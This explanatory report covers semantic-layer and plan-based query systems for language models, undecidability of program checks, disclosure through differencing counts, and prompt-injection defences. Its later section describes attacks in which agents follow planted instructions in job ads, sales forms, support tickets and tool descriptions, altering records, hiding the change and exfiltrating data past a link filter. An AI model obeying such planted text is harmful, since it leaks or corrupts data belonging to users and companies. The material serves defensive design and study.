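Commercial semantic layers generate joins from declarations too. dbt Labs' *Joins*, part of the documentation for MetricFlow, uses the example of a company with a table of purchases called `transactions` and a table of users called `user_signup`. This line requests the average purchase price by date and type of user:

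```
mf query --metrics average_purchase_price --group-by metric_time,user_id__type
```

The request contains no join, so MetricFlow works it out from entities, dbt Labs' term for the keys that link tables. Kim and colleagues' definitions spell out each join, but dbt Labs explains that a MetricFlow modeller declares only the type of key each table has. In `user_signup`, `user_id` is a primary entity, meaning each user appears once. In `transactions`, it is a foreign entity and can repeat, because a user may buy many things. A third type, unique, does not repeat but can be blank.

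dbt Labs lists nine combinations of these types and marks which joins MetricFlow allows. The list comes down to one rule: MetricFlow will attach a second table only if the key does not repeat in that table. Starting from purchases and attaching users is therefore fine, because each purchase matches at most one user. Leaving out the grouping by date, the query would be roughly:

```
SELECT user_signup.type, AVG(transactions.purchase_price)
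FROM transactions
LEFT JOIN user_signup ON transactions.user_id = user_signup.user_id
GROUP BY user_signup.type;
```

Starting from users and attaching purchases would repeat a user's row for each purchase. dbt Labs calls this a fan-out join, and MetricFlow does not allow it. The same rule also rules out the join that doubled the insurer's premium, because a policy's key can repeat in the claims table. When a request combines measures from two tables of events, such as sales and returns, MetricFlow uses a full outer join, which keeps customers who appear in only one table.

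Roles take more preparation because the modeller has to declare each one. dbt Labs' *Entities* describes orders that have both an order date and a delivery date, and a calendar table that assigns each date to a fiscal year. The modeller declares two entities, `ordered_at_entity` and `delivered_at_entity`, and anyone who wants totals by fiscal year has to name one of them. These entities work much like Ai's separate routes for the agent and the policy holder.

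The insurer's `party_role` table is a harder case because each policy's key appears once for every party. MetricFlow's rule forbids attaching such a table to policies. The insurer would first have to prepare separate tables of selling agents and policy holders, each with one row per policy, and decide how to handle joint holders.

MetricFlow also limits each path to two links. It can go from orders to customers to countries, but not on to regions, because with longer paths there can be several routes to the same data. Before running a query, MetricFlow sends the database an `explain` request, which has the database work out how it would run the query without returning the answer. This shows whether the tables and columns exist and whether the database supports the functions in the query.

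A language model can choose the metrics and dimensions for MetricFlow. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, write that if the model chooses the right ones, "the query is guaranteed to be correct", and that a question the layer doesn't cover produces an error. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells the product, but their first claim follows from the design as long as the declarations are true.

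If someone declares `policy_id` a primary entity in a table where it repeats, MetricFlow will allow a join that duplicates premiums. The checks that dbt Labs lists for generated SQL cover missing columns, unsupported functions and ambiguous paths, but not whether a key declared as primary is unique. Ai's compiler also depends on whoever recorded what a row stands for. A short query that counts how often each key occurs would expose the mistake, but someone has to rerun it whenever new data arrives.

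## What can be checked before a plan runs, and what escapes the check?

A company that lets a model write programs might like a tool that reads each program before it runs and confirms that it computes net revenue. No tool can do this for every program. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial question about what programs compute is undecidable, which means that no procedure can answer it correctly for all programs. (A question is trivial here only if the answer is the same for every program.)

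No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it prints net revenue. For any program P, a programmer can write a second program that runs P, ignores its output and then prints net revenue. The second program prints net revenue only if P stops. A tool that could always recognise programs that print net revenue could therefore also determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

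A guard can still classify many programs correctly and reject the ones it can't analyse, if users accept that it will block some good programs. A company can also restrict what the model may write so that the questions it cares about are easy to answer.

### From SQL to a list of names

SQL is more restricted than Python, and a guard can usually identify which tables a query uses. Checking that a model's query computes the same thing as an approved one is much harder. In *Bound to be Complete*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) call two queries equivalent if they return the same results on every possible database, and explain that equivalence is also undecidable. Some tools prove that queries are equivalent but fail to recognise many equivalent pairs. Others, including their own, search for a small database on which the two queries return different results.

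Their example compares two queries on a table of hotels. The first lists the hotels with fewer than four stars and then adds those that cost less than 500. The second lists only the hotels with fewer than four stars. A table containing one three-star hotel at 100 shows that the queries differ, because the first query lists that hotel twice. If the search finds no such table within its size limit, the queries may still give different results on a larger one.

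*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) reports that an earlier tool had passed one set of query pairs as "checked", but a fifth of the pairs were not equivalent. In two pairs, the queries gave different results only on databases with more than a thousand rows.

The same paper removes the gap for conjunctive queries, a smaller language whose queries match rows across tables and require all their conditions to hold, with no "or" and no "not". If two such queries differ at all, they differ on some database with at most 2^*w* × |*Q*| rows, where |*Q*| is the number of times a query uses a table and *w* is the number of columns it reads that affect how often a result repeats. For example, one query might list each distinct name among VIP customers once, while another lists one name per VIP customer. They agree if there is only one VIP customer but differ if there are two called Smith. The formula gives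 2 × 1 = 2 rows, so a search can stop at two-row databases. The result covers counts but not sums, so it would not settle the insurer's premium query.

With a semantic plan, software doesn't have to compare queries, because a person has already reviewed the formula behind each measure. If the plan language contains only 15 measures, 8 groupings and 24 months, there are 2,880 possible plans. The insurer could run every one overnight and compare the totals with its accounts.

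Engineers have long recommended this kind of restriction. W3C (2006), which sets web standards, advised designers to choose the least powerful language that suits the purpose. A draft of that advice, *The Principle of Least Power*, adds that security problems are easier to find in simpler languages, but people resort to clumsy workarounds if a language is too limited.

### The seven checks in PlanCompiler

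PlanCompiler, which Harikumar published in April 2026, checks plans made of steps. Its registry contains 25 kinds of step and records what each takes in and gives out. Suppose a user wants to read a file of employees, keep those who earn more than 40,000, store them in a small database, query it and export the result. In simplified form, the model's plan is:

```
steps:   CSVParser -> DataFilter -> SQLiteConnector
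         -> QueryEngine -> CSVExporter

values:  file_path   = "employees.csv"
         condition   = "salary > 40000"
         db_path     = "out.db"
         table_name  = "employees"
         query       = "SELECT * FROM employees"
         output_path = "output.csv"
```

Software applies seven checks before it assembles the program:

| Check | Example of a plan that fails |
|---|---|
| Every step exists | It uses `SalaryFilter`, which is not in the registry |
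| Every connection joins listed steps | It connects `DataFilter` to a `DataSorter` that it never lists |
| Types match | It passes rows from `DataFilter` straight to `QueryEngine`, which needs a database connection |
| There are no loops | It sends a later step's output back to an earlier step |
| No step stands alone | It lists `DataSorter` but connects it to nothing |
| Each step after the first has one input | It feeds rows from two files into one `DataFilter` |
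| Required values are present | It leaves out the filter's `condition` |

Each check takes a limited amount of work. To look for loops, for example, the software repeatedly removes any step that doesn't need output from a remaining step. If steps remain but none can be removed, the plan contains a loop. However, allowing only one input per step also prevents a plan from joining two tables.

The last check only establishes that a value is present, but Harikumar found during development that even this can matter. The sorting step originally had a default direction, so when a user wanted the highest values first and the model omitted the direction, the program silently put the lowest first. He made the direction compulsory, so the software now rejects a plan without one, though it still accepts a plan that specifies the wrong direction.

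### The loosest field

`QueryEngine` accepts any SQL the model writes, and the checks confirm only that the model wrote something. Of the 22 tasks that PlanCompiler failed in Harikumar's tests, 13 failed because of this step. These tasks required counting records by group, which the `Aggregator` step does, but the model instead gave `QueryEngine` a query with `COUNT(*)` and `GROUP BY`. The plans passed all seven checks and the programs ran without error. But the tests required a column named `count`, which `Aggregator` always produces, and the model's SQL produced one named `COUNT(*)`.

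The numbers in those columns may have been right. Harikumar's tests checked whether the output file existed, its column names, row count, and sort order, and whether the program printed certain text. A query that counted the wrong records could pass if it named the column `count`, so 13 may understate how often the loose field caused trouble.

The type check stopped the other nine failures before anything ran. In seven of them, the model opened a database and then passed the open connection to a step that takes a file name. The user got no answer, because PlanCompiler doesn't let the model try again.

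If one step in a plan accepts SQL, the model can use that step for anything SQL can do with the data it reaches, and checking the plan becomes as hard as checking SQL. PlanCompiler has other loosely restricted fields. The filter's condition is free text, so the checks accept `salry > 40000`, and the misspelling is caught only when the program runs. The plan format also has a `glue_code` field, where the model can write Python to replace the part of the program that calls the steps. This field was empty in every reported run.

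A designer could tighten the filter by splitting it into a column, a comparison and a value. Software could then check the column and comparison against short lists, leaving only the value unrestricted. Ai's system also leaves values unrestricted, because no list could contain every policy number or date a manager might mention. His software instead traces each value to the question, the database or a date calculation. An attacker may still be able to plant a harmful value in an otherwise valid plan.

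Ai's review also compares the plan with the question, which PlanCompiler's checks do not. If the software found "total loss" in the manager's request and the plan leaves it out, the review rejects the plan. Ai tested the separate checker for finished SQL on nine queries he had deliberately broken and four sound ones. It flagged all nine broken queries and none of the sound ones. The result is encouraging, but he chose the nine errors himself, and a checker is most likely to miss errors its designer didn't think of.

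### Eight operations

Restricting a system to a few operations could make it too weak to be useful. Bray and colleagues at the software company MasterControl address this with a language of eight families of operations. Their examples come from manufacturing quality records, where a deviation is a recorded departure from the approved process.

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT | Keeps records that meet a condition | Approved deviations only |
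| SHAPE | Selects or derives the fields to return | How many hours each deviation lasted |
| RELATE | Combines tables | Deviations with the sites where they happened |
| AGGREGATE | Calculates a measure at a stated grain | Deviations per site |
| COMPARE | Sets a figure against a baseline | One site's rate against the company's |
| WINDOW | Selects a period or a place in a sequence | The previous calendar week |
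| RANK | Orders results, with a rule for ties | The three sites with the most deviations |
| SIMILAR | Groups items by a fixed similarity score | Causes described in similar words |

Bray and colleagues first prove that, for any question meeting two conditions, some finite program made from the operations RESTRICT, SHAPE and RELATE gives the exact answer. The question must be expressible using only the facts in the tables, comparisons, and the words "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every", and each unknown in it must have a finite list of candidates. This result is close to one that Edgar Codd established for relational databases in 1972.

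The proof shows how to build the program. To find sites with no deviations, the program starts with all sites and subtracts those that had any. To find sites where every deviation is closed, it starts with all sites and subtracts those with an open deviation. A site that never had a deviation stays on the second list, which is logically correct but might surprise a manager.

These three operations can't count, because they only select and rearrange values that already exist. The scoped completeness theorem adds the other five. It covers any analysis that has a finite number of stages, has no loops, and uses only calculations people have defined and registered in advance. Every such analysis can be written as a program in the eight families that returns the same result and supporting records, or the same declared error. The theorem assumes that the code for each registered calculation matches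 its definition.

The word "scoped" limits the theorem. A question that needs a survival curve falls outside it if nobody has registered survival curves. Bray and colleagues also distinguish what the language can express from what a particular company has approved, which may be much less. The theorem shows that combining the operations loses nothing from the stated class, but not that the class contains most of what users ask.

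Programs in this language are hard to compare. The three relational operations are so expressive that, if databases can be any size, no general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same result. Bray and colleagues don't need such a procedure, because their system runs only programs that people have already reviewed.

### Getting the same 17 again

Bray and colleagues' main example is a question about how many approved temperature-excursion deviations occurred last week. The reviewed program selects approved deviations, narrows them to the previous calendar week and then to those that meet the definition of a temperature excursion, counts the distinct deviation numbers, and returns the count (say, 17) with the records behind it.

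Another system could also return 17 after measuring something else. It might use the last seven days, search the free text instead of the official category, count individual observations, or include voided records. Bray and colleagues therefore treat the answer as the accepted meaning of the question, the number, and the records that support it.

Their replay theorem gives conditions for getting all three back. The repeat run must use the same accepted request, data, user permissions, definitions, rule for choosing the program, program and calculation code, ordering and arithmetic conventions, and output format. If every part behaves deterministically, a successful repeat run returns the same answer and evidence. The proof follows the program step by step, showing that each step receives the same input as before and so passes the same output to the next.

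Suppose a manager later voids one of the 17 deviations. If the program excludes voided records, a fresh run on the live data returns 16. Replaying the request on the saved data still returns 17, with the same deviation numbers, so an inspector can see which record accounts for the difference.

The condition about arithmetic is needed because computers round numbers as they add. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A database that adds the same rows in a different order can therefore return a slightly different total.

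Errors in similarity scores can cause a bigger change. Suppose the program counts a deviation as a temperature excursion if its description scores at least 0.80, and the software calculates scores to within 0.01. A description with a true score of 0.804 might get 0.796, which would reduce the count to 16. Bray and colleagues show that the count is safe if every true score is more than 0.01 from the threshold. For a top-ten list, the true scores in tenth and eleventh place must differ by more than 0.02, because one could come out too low and the other too high.

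### Valid plans that give wrong answers

Replay starts after the system has interpreted the question, so it does not test whether that interpretation is right. Suppose someone asks about "last week" on Wednesday 9 September 2026. The previous calendar week ran from 31 August to 6 September, while the last seven full days ran from 2 to 8 September. Both are valid periods, so a check of the plan's form accepts either. Showing the dates with the answer would help, because the user could then see which period was used and object if it was the wrong one. They could not tell that from a number alone.

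An approved definition may also be wrong, like the mislabelled food metric in the MetricFlow guide. Every replay then repeats the mistake, though the company only has to correct it in one place.

Missing data is harder to deal with. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on hospital records with questions such as which insulin dose a patient first received after their blood potassium rose above 6.0. In one case, the potassium result was from 10:00 and the only relevant insulin dose in the record was from 09:00. An agent reported the 09:00 dose when it should have answered that the record showed no such dose after the potassium result.

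Qiao and colleagues wrote the questions in pairs, changing one condition so that the records supported an answer to one question but not the other. Seven large models averaged 62.2% success on the questions with an answer and 37.9% on those without one. The models wrote their own SQL and Python, so these figures don't measure plan systems. A reviewed program that compares the times correctly would not return the 09:00 dose, but it couldn't detect insulin that a nurse gave at 10:30 and forgot to record. It should therefore report that it found no recorded dose, not that the patient received none.

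### Twelve patients, then eleven

Plans that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a hospital lets staff count patients by ward and diagnosis but doesn't let them see individual diagnoses. A user asks how many patients on a ward have HIV, and the answer is 12. The user then asks for the same count without patients aged 47, and the answer is 11. A user who knows that the ward has only one 47-year-old now knows that this patient has HIV.

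Both plans use permitted measures and filters, and the system calculated both answers correctly. Checking each plan separately therefore gives no reason to stop either.

This can also happen when nobody is trying to extract a secret. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a chapter of course material on privacy, imagines an employer that can see how many employees have lupus. The count is 417 for those who joined before 10 December and 418 for those who joined before 11 December. If only one person joined on 10 December, the employer learns that this person has lupus. A dashboard showing a daily running total would reveal the same thing.

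Like DataSHIELD, many organisations withhold small counts. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) explains that researchers who use data from Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, may not publish any count from 1 to 10, or any figures from which a reader could work one out. The counts of 12 and 11 each pass the minimum, but publishing both breaks the rule because their difference reveals a count of 1. Software that only compares each answer with the minimum would not catch this.

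ResDAC gives an example with a single table of 2,690 patients divided into five age groups. The table hides the number of patients aged 85 and over but shows 1,900, 400, 290 and 94 for the other groups. Subtracting these from the total gives 6. To protect that number, the researcher has to hide a second group's count.

A higher minimum makes accidental disclosure less likely, which Ritchie (2022) gives as the main reason for setting a limit above three. In the early 2000s, a team at the UK's Office for National Statistics tested this on random data and found that the opportunities for such subtraction fell very quickly once the minimum passed five or six. The team settled on ten, but its analysis is now lost. Random data is also a poor guide to what someone could learn by choosing their questions deliberately, and even a minimum of 100 would not have protected the employee with lupus.

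Software can also compare a new request with earlier ones. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to consider the earlier conversation when deciding whether a question is safe. Structured plans make some comparisons easy because software can directly detect, for example, that two requests differ only in their age filter.

A refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose the software refuses the second count whenever it differs from the first by between 1 and 10. The user knows that the ward has one 47-year-old, so a refusal reveals that he has HIV, and an answer of 12 reveals that he doesn't. It is safer to base the decision on how many 47-year-olds are on the ward, whatever their diagnosis. There is only one, so the software refuses whether or not he has HIV. This rule still doesn't protect him if two users pool their answers or one of them already has a published table.

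Differential privacy is a stronger protection. It adds carefully chosen random noise to the answers, so the two counts might come out as 13 and 12, or as 11 and 13, and the difference no longer establishes one patient's diagnosis. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) provides official US guidance on the method.

Adding noise to counts has limits too. *What is Aggregate?* proves that if someone can ask for every possible count about *n* people, and every answer is within α*n* of the truth, they can work out the secret for all but 4α*n* people. With 100 patients and answers accurate to within 5, they would get at least 80 diagnoses right. The hospital therefore has to limit the number of questions or add more noise as questions accumulate. Noisy counts are also unsuitable for an inspector who needs the exact number of deviations. A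 hospital might reasonably give exact counts only to staff who may already see the underlying records, and give everyone else noisy counts or a fixed set of tables that someone has checked as a group.

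## Does a fixed plan stop prompt injection?

A fixed plan stops outsiders from changing which steps run, provided the model finishes planning before it reads any text an outsider could have written. That text can still change the values passed between steps, and a fixed plan gives no protection when the attacker is the user.

### From a chat message to a harmful query

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, so if a chat message or a database record contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. In a text-to-SQL system, the model can then write a query the organisation would not have allowed.

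Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested prompt injection on a small job-advertising site they had built for the purpose. Its chatbot answered questions by writing SQL, and the chatbot's database login could read and change every table. When a visitor asked for the whole table of users, or asked the chatbot to change somebody else's phone number, the model wrote the SQL. Each of these two attacks worked in all 30 attempts. The researchers then added rules to the model's instructions that forbade such queries, but found wordings that got past the rules every time.

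An attacker can also leave the instruction in a record for the model to read later. The researchers posted a job advertisement whose description included instructions for the model to change a user's email address and not mention it. When a different user asked for the descriptions of all the jobs, the chatbot read the advertisement, changed the address and answered the question as usual.

This attack needed a version of the chatbot that could run several queries in a row. A simpler version wrote one query, ran it and turned the result into an answer, so it couldn't run another query after reading the advertisement. But when an advertisement contained a false answer, such as a claim that there were no jobs, the simpler version repeated it in every attempt. A fixed plan likewise stops injected text from triggering new queries, but doesn't stop it from putting false information in the answer.

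These results are from 2023, and even then GPT-4 resisted better than the other models, and the researchers could not reproduce the email attack on it. Better models don't remove the underlying problem, though. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested seven models on a related attack, which tricks an agent into fetching web addresses it should not reach, and found that the models differed a lot in how vulnerable they were. They call the model a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has none. In their analysis, the weakness usually comes from the database or other system that trusts the model's output, not from the model itself.

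### A leak through a sales form

Many companies have a website form where potential customers leave their details, which go straight into the sales records. In 2026, researchers at the security company Zenity Labs put hidden instructions into such a form and showed that they could extract data from Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when an agent later processed the record during routine work, it followed the instructions, looked up other accounts and sent out company names and deal sizes. The attacker needed no login, and no employee had to click anything.

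The agent sent the data out inside an internet address. When a computer looks up an address, the address reaches a server controlled by the address's owner, so an attacker who owns the address can read any text the agent has put into it. This method avoided Salesforce's filter for outgoing links. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August. Poireault names no company that lost data this way.

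A year earlier, another security company had found a similar leak through the same kind of form, as Paganini (2025) reported in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted addresses. The 2026 attack got around that control. Blocking one way for data to leave helped for a while, but the agent still treated text from a public form as instructions.

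A read-only login would not have prevented either leak, because the agent only had to read the records and pass them on. The database company Supabase came to the same view after a 2025 demonstration in which a coding agent read a support ticket containing planted instructions and copied private data into the ticket, where the attacker could see it. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, points out that the agent used an account exempt from row-level security, the database feature that limits each user to certain rows. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says the company had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to obey commands inside them. The warnings reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data, and advised customers to keep agents away from live data.

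### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that some planted instructions will always fool the model. They therefore limit what the system can do once the model has read untrusted text. Four of their six patterns matter most for databases:

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
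|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a list of prepared actions, such as an SQL query with blanks to fill, and never sees the results | It cannot affect the choice, because the model never reads it |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before any of them runs | Change what passes from one call to the next |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the text but has no tools | Mislead the second model, and so change the values it returns |
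| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program first, which can call tools and models without tools | Change the values inside the program |

In the dual-model pattern, the planning model uses the other model's output without receiving its contents. It might output an instruction to extract an email address from a letter, receive only the variable name `$VAR`, and then output an instruction to send a message to `$VAR`. The software fills in the real address just before sending.

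The approved programs that Bray and colleagues use are close to the action-selector pattern, and PlanCompiler's fixed sequence of steps is an example of plan-then-execute. A semantic plan falls between the two, because the model composes a request from prepared parts without first seeing the data.

Code-then-execute, however, uses model-written code. Like a semantic plan, it protects against planted text because the model finishes writing before anyone opens the data. An organisation worried only about instructions hidden in its records could therefore let the model write SQL, as long as the model writes all of it in advance.

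Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose roughly this in their case study of an SQL agent. Their initial agent writes SQL, analyses the results in Python, checks whether they answer the question, and tries again if not. Text in the database can influence the agent each time it reads a result. In the safer design, the model writes the SQL and the Python without seeing any data, and software runs both.

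With a fixed plan, the model can no longer notice when something has gone wrong. If a query for the region "North" returns nothing because the database stores it as "N", the original agent could see the empty result and correct itself, but the safer one can't. A semantic layer avoids some of these failures because someone has already recorded the codes. If the designer lets the model check whether the results are good enough, planted text can reach it again.

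Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also put the Python in a sandbox, but they note that a sandbox doesn't stop confidential data from leaving through the analysis or the charts. They consider asking the user to approve every step but reject this as impractical, because each question and each attempt would add more approvals. Their design also doesn't protect against an attack in the user's own question, since the model has to read the question to write the query.

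### The same steps with different values

Suppose a manager at an insurance company asks for the total premiums sold this year by the broker named in the latest complaint, and wants the figure sent to whoever is handling the complaint. The model writes this plan before reading anything:

```
complaint = latest_complaint()
broker    = extract(complaint.text, "name of the broker")
total     = premiums_sold(broker, year=2026)
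send(complaint.handler_email, total)
```

The customer who wrote the complaint could include a line telling the model to give a different broker's name. `extract` may then return that name, and the third step would total the wrong broker's premiums. If the customer can also influence the field containing the handler's address, the figure could go to a stranger. If the plan also summarised the complaint, the customer could distort the summary. In every case, the software still runs exactly the planned steps in the right order.

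Parameterised queries don't help here, because the name of the wrong broker is a valid value. Security researchers say a fixed plan protects the control flow but not the data flow, which is the data passed between steps.

### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in 2025, protects the data flow by recording where each value came from. One model writes a program from the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, reads any untrusted text. Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that each value's record also includes who may receive it. Before a tool runs, software checks these records against the tool's policy. The policy for `send` could require the address to come from the staff directory, so the software would reject an address taken from a complaint, whatever the complaint said.

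Somebody has to write a policy for every tool, and CaMeL protects only as well as those policies do. Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, uses one rule for all tools. It gives each value two labels, one for how secret it is and one for how far to trust it. If the labels form a simple ranking, the rule is:

```
allowed(value → step)  ⇔  secrecy(value) ≤ clearance(step)
                          ∧ trust(value) ≥ trust_required(step)
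```

When a step combines several values, the result takes the highest secrecy and the lowest trust among them. A model's summary of an untrusted email is therefore also untrusted, so an attacker can't make an instruction trusted by having a model summarize it. SPA applies the same rule to conditions. If a plan says to make a payment when a letter contains the word "approved", whoever wrote the letter decides whether the payment happens, so the payment step takes on the letter's low trust.

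SPA checks the whole plan before any step runs, which is possible because its plan language has only six kinds of step and no free-form code. If the plan fails the check, the request ends. The model gets no second attempt because Girrens and Wang don't want it to keep revising an unsafe plan until one version passes.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) deals with a different source of planted text, the tool descriptions. An agent usually chooses its tools by reading descriptions written by the tools' makers. In one of the paper's attacks, a fare calculator's description contains an instruction to the planning model to leave out a rival calculator. ACE's planning model therefore receives only the user's question and makes up the tools it needs, such as a `FileReader`. A separate step matches each made-up tool with an installed one, considering each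 pair on its own so that one description can't affect how another is judged. Software then checks the labels, and would reject a plan that passes bank details to an email tool cleared only for personal data.

A semantic layer has a similar weak point because the model reads the descriptions in its definitions. Anyone in the company who can edit those descriptions can plant an instruction there, which is another reason to review the definitions like code.

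### What the labels cost

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated offices, banks, travel agencies and chat channels. They ran the tasks once without attacks and made 949 runs with planted instructions. They used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, for planning.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 53.0% | 0.4% |
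| Fixed plan with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed plan, tool descriptions hidden | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Fixed plan with label checks, tool descriptions hidden | 6.7% | 0.0% |

With the fixed plan alone, 4 of the 949 attacks succeeded, all in the simulated bank. The label checks stopped those four, but with them the system completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as without them. About 53% of the runs with label checks ended because a check rejected the plan. Typically, the user had asked for something that depended on outside information. To pay a bill, for example, the system has to take the amount and account number from the bill, and the rule does not distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

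A stronger model would probably write better plans and complete more tasks, but it would not remove these rejections, because they follow from the rule. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields instead of whole results, or raising a value's trust after an explicit check. For example, an insurer could check a broker's name against its register, but this would only establish that the broker exists, not that the complaint is about them.

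The low attack rate for fixed plans also needs some caution. AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to make the agent do something extra, which a fixed plan prevents, so they are a weak test of attacks that alter values. The benchmark also has faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the planted text overwrites the bill that the agent is supposed to pay, so no agent could complete the task. This distorts scores for usefulness during an attack, but not the figures in the middle column above.

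ACE also did well on security. It prevented all 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark, whichever model did the planning. In 2,000 trials on another benchmark, it called the attacker's tool three times, and each time the tool suited the user's request. However, these tests counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's tool ran. In one of Li and colleagues' demonstrations, a malicious fare calculator returned an instruction where ACE required a number, and ACE reported an error, but a false fare would have passed as a number.

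On questions about a small three-table database, ACE gave the right final result 81.0% of the time with GPT-4o and 85.7% with GPT-4.1. Each question cost 10 to 19 cents and took about 15 seconds. Li and colleagues give no score for the same models without ACE, so these figures show that the system is usable but not how much ACE reduces the models' usefulness.

*AutoDojo* (2026) reports results for CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT. Across nine pairings of a defence with a model, at most 6.4% of attacks succeeded, and the agents completed between 26% and 67% of ordinary tasks. An undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63% of ordinary tasks, but 50% of one set of attacks and 35% of another succeeded against it. The wide range in task completion among the defended agents suggests that how much these defences reduce it depends a good deal on the model.

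CaMeL is slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), and it needs more preparation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the model needs a description of each tool's output format, because it writes the code that handles the output before seeing any. For most tools, somebody has to write this description by hand. Databases already record the name and type of every column, so they need less of this work.

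### When the user is the attacker

SPA and ACE both assume that the user is honest. If a user asks the job site's chatbot for everyone's email address, a fixed plan doesn't protect the data, because the request itself is the attack and the plan carries it out.

A semantic plan limits what such a user can do. They can't delete a table if the plan language has no delete operation, or reach a column that isn't in the definitions. But it is safest to assume that a determined user can get the model to produce any plan the language permits. The executor should therefore treat a plan as if the user had typed it. It should pass every value to the database as a parameter, in case a "policy number" contains SQL, and check for itself what the user may see.

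That check can't depend on anything in the plan. Suppose a software company keeps several insurers' policies in one table, and its plans have a field for the insurer. A user at one insurer could claim to work for another, and the model might put that other insurer in the field. The executor therefore has to take the insurer from the user's login and limit the query to that insurer's policies.

Permission to read a table is too coarse for this, as Pedro and colleagues point out, because a user may need to see their own row and nobody else's. Their solution rewrites each query so that it works only on permitted rows. If user 5 gets the model to write `SELECT email FROM users`, the software runs this instead:

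```
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias;
```

The user asks for every address but receives only their own. This restriction also works on SQL that a model wrote, so it doesn't require a semantic plan. Many databases can enforce such access rules themselves, but the rules have to apply to the account the agent uses. In the Supabase demonstration, the database had row-level security, but the agent's account bypassed it.

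If the executor gives each request only the user's own access, a user gains little by tricking the model, because they could have asked for the same data openly. This restriction also limits the damage when an honest user pastes in hostile text from a website or an email. The model may then plan the wrong query, but the result contains only data that the user is allowed to see, and it goes only to them.

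### When the data is the attacker

Suppose instead that the user is honest and a claimant has hidden an instruction in the description of a claim. A manager asks for total losses by agent. In a semantic-plan system, the model receives the question and the definitions but not the claim, so the instruction can't affect the query. If software then displays the result as a table, the claimant's text never reaches a model.

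Many products have a model turn the result into a paragraph. If the result includes text the claimant wrote, that text can carry instructions to the model. A model with no tools can't run another query, but it can still misreport the figures or put them into a link or an image address, which is how the data left Salesforce. Showing the answer as plain text, with no links or images, stops data from leaving this way, and displaying the original table beside the paragraph lets the manager notice a false figure.

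The risk from follow-up questions is easier to overlook. If the manager asks "and last year?", the model needs context from the previous question, and many systems give it the whole conversation, including the earlier results. The model then writes its second plan with the claimant's text in its input. SPA avoids this by showing the planning model a description of each stored result without its contents. In a multi-question version of AgentDojo, SPA without label checks found the right earlier result in 95.4% of the cases where one existed. Hiding the contents lowered the share of completed tasks only slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5%.

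Stored text can also reach the model before it writes the first plan. Some systems help the model by listing values from the database, such as the names of policy holders that resemble a name in the question, so whoever chose one of those names has written part of the model's input. Software can instead do the matching and give the model an arbitrary label in place of the name, as Ai's system does for routes between tables.

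None of these measures helps against false data. If a claimant enters a loss of 50,000 when the real loss was 5,000, the total will be too high, even though the claimant gave the model no instructions and the executor added the figures correctly.

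## What do the rules for health, medicine-making and financial data ask for, and how has a deployed system met them?

None of the main US and EU rules on patient data, drug manufacture and bank models requires an organisation to use plans instead of model-written code. Most of them cover who may see data, what records the organisation keeps, and how it shows that its software works. Plans make some of these duties easier to meet, but model-written queries can often meet them too. A European draft on medicine manufacture comes closest to banning model-written code, but it would keep language models out of critical work whether they write code or fill in plans.

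### Patient records

HIPAA, the US law on health information, has a "minimum necessary" standard that has applied since 2003. Hospitals, health insurers and their contractors must make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information they use, disclose or request to what is needed for the purpose. The standard covers a manager who wants to know how many patients missed an appointment, though it exempts a doctor who requests a record to treat the patient.

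For that manager, a program that copies every patient's record into memory is hard to defend when a query could return just the count. But the same standard applies however the query is written. Model-written SQL can also return just the count, and a semantic plan can request a full list of names if the plan language allows it. A plan language has the advantage of letting the hospital decide in advance which fields and lists to offer to which staff. HIPAA already requires the hospital to work out which staff need which kinds of information.

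HIPAA's security rules also require a hospital to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information, and to review those records regularly. A log of SQL queries could satisfy this, but a reviewer can read a structured plan such as "count of patients, ward 4, diagnosis HIV" much faster than thirty lines of joins and diagnosis codes.

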